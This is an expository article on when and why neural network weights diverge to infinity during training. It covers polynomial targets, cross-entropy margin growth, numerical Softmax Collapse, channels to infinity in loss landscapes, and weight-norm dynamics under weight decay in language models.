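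Random starts are usually worse than this. The usual rules draw the output weights independently with mean zero and set the constant to zero. The output at each input then averages to zero over many draws, so the average squared error there is the square of the label plus the variance of the output. The average loss is therefore at least that of a network that always outputs zero, which is 0.2 for x². This is more than twice the highest loss the threshold could allow.

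Random Gaussian weights have a positive probability of starting below the threshold. The weights with a loss below ε form an open set, which is not empty because the infimum of the loss is zero, and Gaussian weights fall into any non-empty open set with positive probability. As with Chatterjee's random starts, the theorem gives no useful lower bound on this probability.

Once the infimum of the loss is zero, adding neurons can lower the threshold ε or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it. If one copies a hidden neuron and divides its output weight between the two copies, the network computes the same function, and a critical point remains a critical point. A wider network therefore has all the critical values of a narrower one. It may still be easier to get below the threshold with a wider network.

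The theorem applies once the loss falls below ε, even if training starts with a higher loss. Whether the loss falls that far depends on the saddles and local minima on the way, and the theorem doesn't cover this early part of training.

### Finite steps

The dichotomy and the threshold hold for gradient flow. Kranz and colleagues state that they cannot yet extend their methods to gradient descent or stochastic gradient descent, because they cannot control the curvature of the loss when the weights escape.

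Near members of the family f_h with small h, the largest curvature of the mean squared error is about 16/h⁴, mainly because a small change to both biases shifts the output by a large amount. The stability limit on the step size is 2 divided by the curvature, or about h⁴/8. This limit shrinks in proportion to the loss, which is h⁴/5184.

| h | Mean squared error | Largest stable step size |
|---|---|---|
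| 1 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.01 | 1.9 × 10⁻¹² | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ |

With a fixed step size of 0.01, gradient descent becomes unstable near this family once the error is below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. It may then oscillate or move to flatter regions with different weights, but no theorem yet establishes which will happen.

Kranz and colleagues suggest proving that the loss satisfies a generalised smoothness condition, which bounds the curvature by a function of the gradient's length. This condition cannot hold for all weights here, because along f_h the gradient's length stays at about 0.05 as h shrinks, while the curvature grows without bound. A proof would have to use special properties of the training path, and they allow for a condition that holds only along that path.

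One part of the argument still holds for finite steps. If the loss never attains its infimum, any method that drives the loss towards the infimum also drives the norm of the weights to infinity. Gallon and colleagues add a version for noisy training. If the loss merely keeps returning to values ever closer to the infimum, the norm of the weights still exceeds every bound at some point, although it may shrink again in between. For gradient descent, a proof that the loss goes to the infimum is missing.

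### Why the guarantees for wide networks still hold

The theorems for very wide networks, which assume more weights than training examples, guarantee convergence to a zero-loss solution. The result on polynomial targets guarantees escape, but it does not conflict with those theorems because it assumes more training examples than weights.

| Situation | What gradient flow does | Does a zero-loss solution exist? |
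|---|---|---|
| Very wide network, squared loss, random start | loss tends to zero, weights converge | yes |
| Smooth network that can fit the data, loss below ε | loss tends to zero, weights converge or escape | yes |
| Smooth network, polynomial target, many examples, loss below ε | loss tends to zero, weights escape | no |
| Smooth network, generic labels, more examples than weights, loss below ε | loss tends to a positive infimum, weights converge or escape | no |

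In the second row, an initial loss below the threshold does not determine which of the two outcomes occurs. In the one-weight example, the starts 0.5 and 2 both have a loss below the threshold of ⅛, yet one leads to the zero-loss solution and the other escapes. The theorems for wide networks have a stronger conclusion because they assume both a low initial loss and a gradient that stays large compared with the loss throughout a ball around the start.

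A fast enough fall in the loss also rules out escape. Between the times T and 2T, the speed limit allows the weights to move by at most √(T·L(θ(T))). If the infimum is zero and the loss falls at least as fast as 1/t^p for some p > 1, this bound shrinks by a constant factor with each doubling of T, so the total distance is finite and the weights converge. The proofs for wide networks establish that the loss falls exponentially, which therefore rules out escape. The loss can fall at the rate 1/t while the weights escape, as in the example e^θ, but not at the rate 1/t^1.1.

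## Why do the weights grow without bound in classification?

In classification, the weights grow without bound because of the loss function, whatever the activation function, whereas for polynomial targets they do so because no smooth network of fixed size reproduces the target exactly. The loss in classification must go to zero once it falls below a threshold, which is often a known number.

### A loss that is never zero

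Suppose each label y is 1 or −1, and the network predicts the sign of its output f(x). The margin of an example is q = y·f(x), which is positive exactly when the prediction is correct. The exponential loss is e^(−q) and the logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−q)). The logistic loss falls from 0.69 at q = 0 to 0.0067 at q = 5 and 0.000045 at q = 10, but no finite margin makes it zero.

With more than two classes, the network outputs one number, called a logit, for each class, and the usual loss is cross-entropy. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, write this loss as log(1 + e^(−m)). Here m is the logit of the correct class minus the logarithm of the sum of e^z over the logits z of all other classes. Cross-entropy is thus the logistic loss with m as the margin.

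Suppose some weights classify every training example correctly. Multiplying the weights and biases of the last layer by c > 1 multiplies every output by c. As c grows, every example's loss falls towards zero. The infimum of the loss is therefore zero, but no finite weights attain it. This holds for any network whose last layer has no activation function, including very wide networks that have a zero-loss solution for the squared loss.

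If the training set contains the same input with both labels, the infimum of the loss is positive, but the weights may still grow without bound. For example, suppose a linear classifier w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is trained on the input (1, 0) with both labels and the input (0, 1) with label 1. The best w₁ is 0, but increasing w₂ always lowers the loss. With w₁ = 0, the mean logistic loss approaches ⅔ · ln 2 ≈ 0.46 as w₂ goes to infinity.

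### One weight

Let f(x) = wx, with a single example x = 1 and label 1. Under the logistic loss, the gradient flow is w' = 1/(1 + e^w). From w = 0, its solution satisfies

w + e^w = t + 1,

so for large t the weight is about ln t and the loss about 1/t.

| Time | Weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.000001 |

The weight goes to infinity, but it would take about 3 × 10⁴³ units of time to reach 100. The starting value hardly matters, because a weight that starts at −5 reaches 0 after 6 units of time and then follows the same path as one that starts at 0.

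As this loss falls, its curvature shrinks too, so a fixed step size stays stable indefinitely. Near the softplus parabola, the curvature instead grows without bound as the loss falls.

### Linear classifiers

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that the weights of a linear classifier without a bias grow without bound on every dataset that some weight vector w* classifies perfectly. The result holds for gradient descent with a small enough fixed step size, from any starting point. Moving the weights in the direction of w* raises every margin, so the loss always slopes downhill in that direction and no finite w is a critical point. Gradient descent with small steps drives the gradient to zero, which can happen only if all margins go to infinity.

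They also found the direction of the escape:

w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1, and the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. Of all perfect classifiers, the one with the direction of ŵ has its decision boundary furthest from the nearest example. The weights approach it because e^(−q) falls so fast with q that, once the weights are large, the examples with the smallest margins supply almost the whole gradient.

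The loss falls like 1/t, but the direction of the weights converges only like 1/ln t. For example, with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 2), both labelled 1, and the summed exponential loss, the limiting direction is ŵ = (1, ½). From zero weights, gradient flow gives w₁ = ln(1 + t) and w₂ = ½ ln(1 + 4t). The ratio w₂/w₁ is 0.65 at time 100, 0.55 at time 10⁶ and 0.525 at time 10¹², when the loss is about 10⁻¹². Soudry and colleagues use this slow convergence to explain why a classifier can keep improving on new data long after its training loss has become tiny. They stress that the limit is specific to gradient descent and that Adam, for example, changes it.

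### An explicit threshold for deep networks

Unlike a linear classifier, a deep network does not reach zero loss from every start. Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li gave a sufficient condition for reaching it in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*. The condition applies to homogeneous networks, the class in Ji and Telgarsky's theorem, where scaling all weights by c > 0 scales the output by c^D. For ReLU networks without biases, D is the number of layers.

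Let S be the sum of the exponential losses e^(−q_i) of all N examples. The condition, which Ji and Telgarsky later adopted, is that S < 1 at some point in training, so that the network already classifies every example correctly. Gradient flow from there drives S to zero and the norm of the weights to infinity. A short proof combines an inequality of Lyu and Li with an argument from the previous section:

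1. Homogeneity means that q_i(cθ) = c^D q_i(θ). Differentiating at c = 1 gives θ·∇q_i = D·q_i, and therefore −θ·∇S = D Σ q_i e^(−q_i).
2. Since e^(−q_i) ≤ S, every margin is at least log(1/S). Hence ‖θ‖·|∇S| ≥ D·S·log(1/S).
3. Along any gradient flow, ‖θ‖·|∇S| comes arbitrarily close to zero at a sequence of times. S starts below 1 and never rises, so log(1/S) stays above a positive number. S must therefore tend to zero.
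4. S is positive at all finite weights, so the norm must go to infinity.

For the logistic loss and cross-entropy, the threshold on the sum is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the logistic loss at a margin of zero.

The second step also explains why this threshold is known, unlike the ε of Kranz and colleagues. For a homogeneous network, the inequality rules out every critical value between 0 and 1, both at finite weights and at infinity. A summed loss below 1, which anyone can check for during training, also proves that the infimum is zero, whereas ε is a distance from an infimum that may be unknown.

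### How hard the threshold is to reach

The threshold applies to the summed loss, so it is strict for large datasets. With 50,000 examples, the mean logistic loss must be below 0.000014. If all margins are equal, each must be at least about 11.2. A network with all margins equal to 1 also classifies every example correctly, but its mean loss is 0.31. If that network has three layers, multiplying all its weights by 2.24 is enough to meet the threshold, since 2.24³ ≈ 11.2. So any weights that classify every example correctly can be scaled up to give a sufficiently good starting point.

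The hard part is reaching a loss below the threshold, which the theorem does not guarantee. A network that outputs zero everywhere has a summed loss of N for the exponential loss and N ln 2 for the logistic loss, which is N times the threshold in both cases. Random starts with small outputs are close to this level, so training must first lower the loss by about a factor of N. For very wide networks, proofs such as that of Zou and colleagues show that gradient descent at least classifies every training example correctly.

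For a linear network with two weights, a and b, and one example with input 1 and label 1, the exponential loss is e^(−ab). Gradient flow from (a, b) = (1, −1) again converges to the saddle at the origin, where the loss is exactly 1, so the threshold cannot be higher than 1 here.

### How fast deep networks escape

Lyu and Li also proved that log(1/S)/‖θ‖^D, a smoothed version of the smallest margin divided by ‖θ‖^D, never falls once S is below 1. This keeps the norm from growing faster than the margins require, and the inequality in step 2 then gives the rates. The loss falls like

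1/(t (ln t)^(2 − 2/D))

and the norm grows like (ln t)^(1/D). For D = 1, these are the rates for linear classifiers.

Depth slows the growth of the weights further. In the two-weight network started at a = b = 1, each weight is about 4.2 at time 10⁶, and the loss is about 3 × 10⁻⁸. The single weight above is 13.8 at that time, with a loss of 10⁻⁶.

The theorem also covers gradient descent with small steps if the network is smooth in its weights, for example with the activation z². Lyu and Li left open whether it holds for ReLU networks with finite steps.

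### Residual connections

Homogeneity excludes biases and residual connections, which most modern networks have. Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, extended the result to networks that are nearly homogeneous, meaning that θ·∇f and D·f differ by an amount that grows more slowly than ‖θ‖^D. For the exponential loss, their condition is that at some time

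mean loss < e^(−p(‖θ‖))/N,

where p is an explicit polynomial that measures the departure from homogeneity. It is zero for homogeneous networks, which gives back the condition S < 1. Otherwise the threshold falls as the weights grow.

For example, f = a(b + 1) is a residual version of the two-weight network. Here θ·∇f − 2f = −a, which gives p(‖θ‖) = ‖θ‖. With one example of input 1 and label 1, the condition becomes e^(−f) < e^(−‖θ‖), or f > ‖θ‖. The start (1, 0) classifies the example correctly, but f and ‖θ‖ are both 1, so it just misses the condition. Gradient flow raises b, and the condition holds from then on. It also holds immediately after training starts from zero weights. Cai and colleagues prove a similar result for a two-layer residual network.

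Once the loss is below the threshold, the loss and the norm of the weights follow the same rates as in the homogeneous case. Under further technical conditions, the results also hold for gradient descent with large steps.

### Which classifier the weights approach

As the weights grow without bound, their direction converges. Ji and Telgarsky proved this in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*. They also proved that, for homogeneous networks with sufficiently smooth gradients, gradient flow eventually moves the weights in the direction they already point.

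Lyu and Li identified the limit as a Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) point of the problem of making ‖θ‖ as small as possible while keeping every margin at least 1. A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for a solution, much as a critical point satisfies the first-order condition for a minimum. Every KKT point is the solution for linear classifiers, but a KKT point may not be a solution for deep networks.

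*On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) shows that the limit direction solves the margin problem in fully connected linear networks of any depth, but not always in ReLU networks. The ReLU counterexample has two hidden neurons and the inputs (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both with label 1. Suppose that the first neuron starts active on both inputs with a positive output weight, while the second is inactive on both. The second neuron never changes, and the first turns towards the direction (0, 1). To reach a margin of 1 on both inputs, the first neuron needs input weights (0, 2) and an output weight of 2, so ‖θ‖² = 8. If each neuron handled one input, ‖θ‖² = 3.9 would be enough. With the inputs (1, 0.01) and (−1, 0.01), the single neuron needs ‖θ‖² = 200, while two neurons handling one input each still need only about 4.

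This limit is not even a local optimum, because a small change that brings in the second neuron allows a smaller norm. If the weights are drawn symmetrically around zero, the probability of such a start is about 0.6%. It is equally likely that both neurons start inactive on both inputs, in which case the loss never falls.

In two-layer fully connected ReLU networks, the KKT point is a local optimum if, in the limit direction, no hidden neuron receives an input of exactly zero from any example, but it may not be the global optimum. This does not stop the loss from going to zero. The initialisation affects how large the final classifier's margin is relative to the size of its weights.

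### When the computed loss is exactly zero

On a computer, the cross-entropy loss does reach zero. Standard code computes 1 + e^(−m), and when the margin m is large enough, the sum rounds to 1, whose logarithm is 0. Barron and colleagues give the margins at which this happens in three number formats. The last column shows when the one-weight example would reach each margin.

| Format | Margin where the computed loss becomes 0 | True loss there | Time in the one-weight example |
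|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 (16 bits) | 5.5 | 0.004 | 250 |
| fp32 (32 bits) | 16.6 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.6 × 10⁷ |
| fp64 (64 bits) | 36.7 | 10⁻¹⁶ | 9 × 10¹⁵ |

A reported loss of exactly zero in classification is therefore a rounding error and does not mean that training has found a zero-loss solution.

In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on tasks such as addition modulo 113. After the networks reached 100% training accuracy, the gradient pointed largely in the direction that scales up the logits without changing any prediction. The logits kept growing until the loss rounded to zero for many examples, which the paper calls "Softmax Collapse", and test accuracy then stopped improving. The collapse came earlier in 32-bit than in 64-bit floating point.

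Rounding can also make the weights grow faster. In exact arithmetic, the gradients for an example's logits add up to zero. After the collapse, the gradient for the correct class is exactly zero, but those for the other classes remain positive. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, show that this imbalance sets up a feedback loop:

1. The average of the last layer's weight vectors drifts in the direction opposite to the average of that layer's inputs.
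2. The drift pushes the inputs further the other way, and both averages grow exponentially, whereas theory for exact arithmetic predicts logarithmic growth of the weights.
3. The margins of some examples eventually fall below the rounding limit, and their gradients reappear.
4. Adam divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes, which by then is tiny. The next update is typically about 50 times larger than the one before, and the loss jumps back to the level of random guessing.

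Computing only the loss in fp64, while keeping the weights in fp32, removed these spikes. Liu and colleagues add that on more practical tasks, the same imbalance can inflate the weights without a visible spike. Fast weight growth in a real classifier is therefore weak evidence for the slow, unbounded growth that the theorems describe.

Barron and colleagues instead corrected the formula so that it never adds e^(−m) to 1. In one task without weight decay, test accuracy under the standard formula fell from 61% to 23% when margins reached the fp32 limit. With the corrected formula, it rose to 85%.

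With the corrected formula, weight decay determines where the margins stop growing. Adam computes its step by dividing the average gradient by the gradient's typical size plus a small constant δ. The steps therefore stay full size as long as gradients are much larger than δ. Once gradients fall below δ, the steps shrink and weight decay balances them. Since gradients shrink like e^(−m), this happens at a margin of about log(1/δ), which is 18.4 for the common setting δ = 10⁻⁸. The measured margins were 17.9 for this setting and 36.8 for δ = 10⁻¹⁶. Without weight decay, the margins kept rising.

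The equilibrium at 18.4 is just above the fp32 limit of 16.6, which explains why the spikes appear at Adam's default setting. Barron and colleagues note that margins this large are uncommon in standard large-scale training.

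## Do the weights run off to infinity in actual training runs?

The divergence theorems describe gradient flow over unlimited time. A real run takes finitely many steps, usually with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or Adam, and its weights are finite when it stops. Kranz and colleagues ran experiments alongside their proofs, and the norm of the weights grew in every experiment. How strongly this supports divergence depends on the task.

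### Polynomial targets

Kranz and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on polynomials in one, two and four variables, each variable between −1 and 1. The one-variable target was

x¹⁰ − 2x⁸ + 2x⁵ + 3x³ − 2x² + 5.

Each training set had 10,000 random points, and each step used 100 of them. The team tried five smooth activation functions that their theorem covers and averaged every curve over 20 random starts. They ran SGD with a learning rate of 0.01 on the one-variable target and Adam with a learning rate of 0.005 on all three targets.

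| Variables | Degree | Neurons per hidden layer | Weights | Width that the theorem requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10, 20, 10 | 461 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 20, 40, 20 | 1,741 | 19 |
| 4 | 11 | 20, 40, 20 | 1,781 | 1,361 |

The training points outnumber the weights in all three cases, so with probability one there is no zero-loss solution. The theorem guarantees that the infimum of the loss is zero for the first two targets. For the third, the widest layer has 40 neurons and the formula requires 1,361, but the formula often requires far more than necessary.

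The smaller network, with layers of 20, 40 and 20 neurons, is also large enough for the infimum to be zero. The first layer needs 19 neurons to approximate the required powers of single variables, if the second layer squares x₂³ to obtain x₂⁶. The second layer can also multiply pairs of these powers, using four neurons per product, and the third can complete the one term that has three factors.

The error fell towards zero in these runs while the norm of the weights rose significantly. Kranz and colleagues conclude that the sufficiently good initialisation their theorem assumes is not needed in practice. But the theorem also covers runs that drop below its threshold ε only later in training. Nobody knows ε for these networks, so that may have happened here.

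### Is a growing norm evidence of divergence?

The norm of the weights can grow for a long time and then stop. If a model with one weight learns y = 100x from a start at zero, the weight grows to 100 and stays there. Halfway through, its curve looks much like the early part of a run in which the weight grows without bound.

A better test is to plot the norm against the loss on logarithmic axes. In the family f_h of softplus networks, the output weights grow tenfold each time the error falls 100-fold, whereas near a zero-loss solution the norm levels off while the loss keeps falling. The plot would separate the two cases if the run lasts long enough. Training the same networks on a target they can represent exactly, such as the output of another network of the same shape, would also help. The experiments include no such comparison, and averages over 20 starts can hide unusual runs.

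Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate per step, however small the gradient is, so the speed limit for gradient flow does not apply. With 461 weights and a learning rate of 0.005, the norm of the weights can grow by about 0.1 in a single step. Kranz and colleagues chose Adam because SGD with a fixed learning rate slows down as the gradients shrink.

For these targets, the norm must grow if the loss goes to zero, so the main uncertainty is whether SGD and Adam bring the loss to zero. That question is open, and a finite run cannot settle it because the loss could later level off at a tiny positive value.

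### Two differential equations and MNIST

Kranz and colleagues then trained GELU networks with Adam on what they call real-world tasks. The networks had to compute the solution at a fixed time for two partial differential equations with ten variables. The solution at a point x is the average of a known function over the random end points of a process that starts at x. The method uses the function's value at a single random end point as the label at each step and relies on training to average out the noise.

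The first equation describes the spread of heat from the starting function |x|². Its exact solution is

u(t, x) = |x|² + 10t,

which is again a polynomial of degree two in x. This task therefore belongs with the earlier ones. Its layers of 50 neurons fall just short of the sufficient width of 56, but two neurons can approximate each of the ten squares, so 20 are enough.

The training loss cannot approach zero because the labels are random. At time t, the label for x has variance 4t|x|² + 20t², and the expected squared loss is this variance plus the squared distance from the exact solution. The published curve shows only the squared distance, divided by the size of the solution. If that distance goes to zero, the weights must still diverge, but the training loss tends to a positive infimum.

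The second equation is the Black–Scholes equation, which is used to price financial options. Its solution is smooth and grows at most linearly with the asset prices, so the growth argument that rules out polynomials does not apply to it. No theorem establishes whether any weights attain the infimum.

The last task was to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. A network with two hidden layers of 256 GELU neurons reached a test accuracy of 97.93% after 30,000 steps of Adam, and its weights grew throughout. But it was trained with the cross-entropy loss, which makes the weights grow with any activation function, so this run isn't evidence that the activation function causes the growth.

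Kranz and colleagues describe their experiments as a proof of concept, limited in the variety and size of the datasets.

### Copied neurons and plateau saddles

Stronger evidence comes from *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, in which Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) examined individual runs and looked for how the weights escape to infinity. They started from a result that Kenji Fukumizu and Shun-ichi Amari proved in 2000. Copying a hidden neuron at a critical point and splitting its output weight a into γa and (1 − γ)a gives a critical point of the larger network for every number γ, so these points form an infinitely long line of equal loss.

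Most points on such lines are saddles, but under certain conditions a segment of the line consists of local minima. Martinelli and colleagues call this segment a plateau saddle because it has saddles at both ends. A run that ends there has finite weights and one redundant neuron.

To see how often this happens, they trained 3,100 networks with one to five hidden neurons on a function of two variables, using a numerical solver to follow gradient flow closely. When the neurons had no biases, 10–30% of runs ended on a plateau saddle. With biases, almost none did, and theory suggests that such end points are also very unlikely in networks with several layers or outputs.

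### Channels to infinity

Near the lines, however, Martinelli and colleagues found long valleys, which they call channels to infinity, where the loss keeps falling extremely slowly. Along a channel, the input weights of two neurons approach each other while their output weights diverge with opposite signs. In one example, a small push to one side of a saddle line led to a finite minimum, and a small push to the other side led into a channel.

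The two neurons do not cancel out. Let w be the average of their input weight vectors, 2δ the distance between them and u the unit vector along their difference, so that the input weights are w + δu and w − δu. Write the output weights as

a₁ = c/2 + v/(2δ),  a₂ = c/2 − v/(2δ).

Expanding the activation function σ around w·x gives

σ((w ± δu)·x) = σ(w·x) ± δ(u·x)σ'(w·x) + (terms of order δ²).

In the weighted sum of the two neurons, the large parts v/(2δ) cancel in the first term and add up in the second. What remains is

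c·σ(w·x) + v(u·x)·σ'(w·x) + (terms of order δ²).

As δ goes to zero, the pair therefore acts as one ordinary neuron plus a linear function v(u·x) multiplied by a "gate" σ'(w·x). For softplus, the gate is the logistic function, which lies between 0 and 1. Such gated linear units are a standard component of language models.

For example, with one input, w = 1, c = 0 and v = 1, two softplus neurons approach x/(1 + e^(−x)), the swish activation function. At δ = 0.1, the output weights are 5 and −5 and the largest error is about 0.002. At δ = 0.01, they are 50 and −50 and the largest error is about 0.00002. No finite weights make the two neurons exactly equal to swish.

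More neurons can produce higher derivatives. Three can form a term with σ'', which requires output weights that grow like 1/δ². The weights of the softplus network that approximates x² diverge in much the same way, except that the network's constant term replaces the third neuron.

Progress along a channel is slow. The loss exceeds its limit by an amount proportional to δ², and the size b of the output weights is proportional to 1/δ, so the excess loss is proportional to 1/b² and its slope to 1/b³. Gradient flow then gives b' ∝ 1/b³, so b grows like t^(1/4) and the excess loss falls like 1/√t, the same rates as in the one-weight example from the first section. Making the output weights ten times larger therefore takes 10,000 times as much training time.

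Accordingly, Martinelli and colleagues never saw 1/δ exceed a few hundred within a reasonable computing budget, although their solver never stopped in a channel. To reach smaller values of δ, they repeatedly halved it by hand and let the solver readjust the other weights. In a network with 81 weights, c, v, w and u approached fixed values and the loss kept falling in proportion to δ², as the expansion predicts.

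This agrees with Kranz and colleagues' theorem. The norm grows like 1/δ and the gradient shrinks like δ³, so their product goes to zero, which is the condition for an asymptotic critical value.

### How often training enters a channel

Martinelli and colleagues trained 4,420 small networks from Glorot's random initialisation. Most had one hidden layer with 2, 4, 8 or 16 neurons and equally varied numbers of inputs, and some had two or three hidden layers of four neurons. The targets were a valley-shaped test function and random functions of four degrees of roughness. They counted a run as a channel if it met three criteria:

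- The norm of the weights exceeded 1,000.
- At least two neurons had input weight vectors that pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle) below 0.001.
- More than 90% of the movement of the weights took place within the weights of the neurons that formed the channel.

The last criterion makes this better evidence than a growing norm alone, because it ties the growth to a specific mechanism. It can still miss runs that entered a channel but stopped before travelling far enough.

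By this measure, training reached channels on every dataset with what Martinelli and colleagues call a "substantial probability", and more often when the target was rougher. Channels also appeared with other smooth activation functions, including the logistic function. In networks with three hidden layers, they occurred in every layer, sometimes in several at once. Some channels involved more than two neurons. ReLU networks differ on finite data because their kinks can stop the flow, but a ReLU channel exists when the data are unlimited.

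The runs that entered channels ended with about the same distribution of losses as the runs that reached finite minima. These losses were generally well above zero, since even the largest single-layer network had only 289 weights for 10,000 training examples.

Martinelli and colleagues expect channels in large models as well, because the mechanism involves only two neurons in a fully connected layer, but have not yet measured how common the channels are there.

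### A best fit that lies at infinity

In one example with four weights, the best solution of all lies at the end of a channel. The network has two neurons without biases and the activation σ(z) = erf(z/√2), an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The target is

σ(5x + 2.5) + σ(5x − 2.5),

which rises from −2 to 0 near x = −0.5 and from 0 to 2 near x = 0.5. The inputs are normally distributed, and the loss is an exact average over them instead of a finite sample.

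A single neuron cannot reproduce the flat step in the middle of this target. The gated term can flatten the middle of the curve, and the best limit is approximately

2.0·σ(3.2x) − 6.7x·σ'(3.2x).

With input weights of 3.3 and 3.1, the output weights are already about −33 and 35. The mean squared error falls towards about 0.001 along this channel, but only to 0.043 along a second one. A plateau saddle, where both neurons act as one, has an error of 0.047. Martinelli and colleagues showed that the end points of both channels are stable, so nearby gradient flows converge towards them.

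This example shows the difference between the loss tending to zero and the loss tending to its infimum, which the phrase "escape to infinity" can obscure.

| Escape under gradient flow | Loss tends to | Is this the infimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial target, large enough network, loss below ε | zero | yes |
| Cross-entropy, network without biases, summed loss below ln 2 | zero | yes |
| Four weights, better channel | about 0.001 | yes |
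| Four weights, worse channel | about 0.043 | no |
| One-weight example, correct output −½, start at 2 | 0.125 | no |

Only the first two rows resemble successful training with no zero-loss solution. In the third, the escaping run finds the best available fit, which is imperfect. In the last two, a different initialisation would have given a lower loss. Weight growth alone does not distinguish these cases.

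### How the step size stops an escape

A channel becomes flatter in the direction of escape but more sharply curved across it. A small change to one neuron's input weights changes the output in proportion to that neuron's output weight, which grows like 1/δ. For the squared loss, the curvature in this direction is proportional to the square of that effect, so the sharpness (the largest curvature) grows like 1/δ².

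Because of the stability limit 2/η on the sharpness, gradient descent with step size η cannot follow the channel beyond a gap δ proportional to √η. In the four-weight example, if the loss is half the mean squared error, the sharpness is about 0.14/δ². This gives the following limits:

| Step size η | Smallest stable δ | Output weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.085 | about ±40 |
| 0.001 | 0.0085 | about ±400 |

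A step size 100 times smaller leaves a gap ten times smaller, and the remaining excess loss, which is proportional to δ², falls 100-fold.

Martinelli and colleagues confirmed this on 4,096 examples with SGD at a learning rate of 0.1 and Adam at 0.001. In runs of about 50,000 passes through the data, both methods easily found the entrance to a channel and then got stuck in its early part. Such a run appears to have converged to a flat minimum with moderate weights. A small penalty on the weights has a similar effect, since the reduction in loss from larger weights soon becomes smaller than the added penalty.

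Bolte, Le and Pauwels (2025) proved in *Convergence of optimizers implies eigenvalue filtering at equilibrium* that, for almost all starting points and step sizes η, gradient descent cannot converge to a critical point whose sharpness exceeds 2/η. The loss must be definable and twice continuously differentiable. If a run with a fixed step size converges on a polynomial target that has no zero-loss solution, it therefore ends at a critical point with positive loss and a sharpness of at most 2/η. If the run doesn't converge, the theorem does not determine whether it oscillates or follows a flatter route to infinity.

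Experiments can therefore mislead in both directions. A weight norm that is still growing may level off later, and one that has levelled off might have grown larger with a smaller step size.

### Weight norms in language models

Weights in language models also grow for another reason. Many of the weight matrices feed into a normalisation layer, so multiplying such a matrix W by a positive constant leaves the loss unchanged, exactly or approximately. The gradient for W is then perpendicular to W, and gradient flow keeps the norm constant. But gradient descent takes finite steps, and by Pythagoras' theorem a perpendicular step of length s increases the norm from ‖W‖ to √(‖W‖² + s²). With steps of equal length, the norm grows like the square root of the number of steps. This growth comes from the finite step size alone, not from the lack of a minimiser.

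Other optimisers can make the weights grow faster. Muon, a recent optimiser for language models, replaces the gradient with a matrix whose nonzero singular values are all 1, so its steps do not shrink when the gradient does. *MuonGS* (Glentis, Li and Hong, 2026) illustrates the worst case with the loss e^(tr W) for a 2×2 matrix W, where tr W is the sum of the diagonal entries. This is a matrix version of the loss e^θ from the first section, where θ moves only logarithmically under gradient flow. Under Muon, the norm of W grows linearly, from 5.7 to about 5,700 in 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.04.

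Weight decay of strength λ prevents this. Glentis and colleagues prove that under Muon with weight decay, the norm of a matrix never exceeds the larger of its starting value and √p/λ, where p is the matrix's smaller dimension. In the example above, with λ = 0.2, √p/λ is 7.1. For a 2,048×2,048 matrix with λ = 0.1, it is about 450, compared with a starting norm of 41 if the weights have a standard deviation of 0.02. *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) also proves that the norm stays bounded with probability one if η is at most 1/λ.

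In practice, the norm usually settles at a level where growth and decay balance. If an update of length ηU is perpendicular to the weights on average, it adds η²U² to the squared norm, while weight decay removes about 2ηλ‖W‖². The two are equal when

‖W‖ = U·√(η/(2λ)).

Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, derive a more exact version that includes momentum, under the idealised assumption that gradients are pure noise. They tested it with AdamW by doubling η and halving λ, which should double the norm. The norms of the query and key matrices in one attention layer did roughly double, while the training loss hardly changed. In a model with 1.2 billion weights, the norms also rose and fell with the learning rate, as expected. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) found similar agreement for Muon until about step 300,000, when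 too little training remained for the norm to keep up with the changing predicted value.

Measurements without weight decay point the other way:

- *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compared runs with and without it for models of a billion weights, both standard language models and diffusion models, which fill in masked words. Removing weight decay always increased the norm, whether the model saw 96 billion tokens once or one billion tokens 96 times.
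- *Variance Control via Weight Rescaling in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that the spread of the weights in a Llama-style model of similar size kept growing without weight decay, while weight decay partly contained it.
- *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports lower weight norms with weight decay in models based on OLMo-2-1B.

The effect of weight decay on the loss varies. In the runs of Wen and colleagues, it raised the loss early in training but led to a lower final loss. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* found that, with a single pass through the data, weight decay gave no benefit and training progressed faster without it. Glentis and colleagues designed an optimiser that lets the weight norm grow, but no faster than the square root of the number of steps. In long runs with models of 160 and 400 million weights, it reached a lower validation loss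 than a version of Muon that holds the norm constant.

*OPEN-1B* (2026) gives the most detailed record of a single run, in which a model with 1.6 billion weights was trained on 400 billion tokens with AdamW and λ = 0.1. The norms of the query and key matrices stopped growing after 120 to 180 billion tokens, or roughly 26,000 to 39,000 steps. At the peak learning rate of 0.00045, weight decay alone would shrink a weight by a factor of e in about 22,000 steps, so the timing is consistent with growth and decay reaching a balance. The value matrices, which do not feed directly into a normalisation layer, grew throughout the run, but more and more slowly. The input embeddings had no weight decay but still stopped growing after about 250 billion tokens, perhaps partly because the learning rate was falling.

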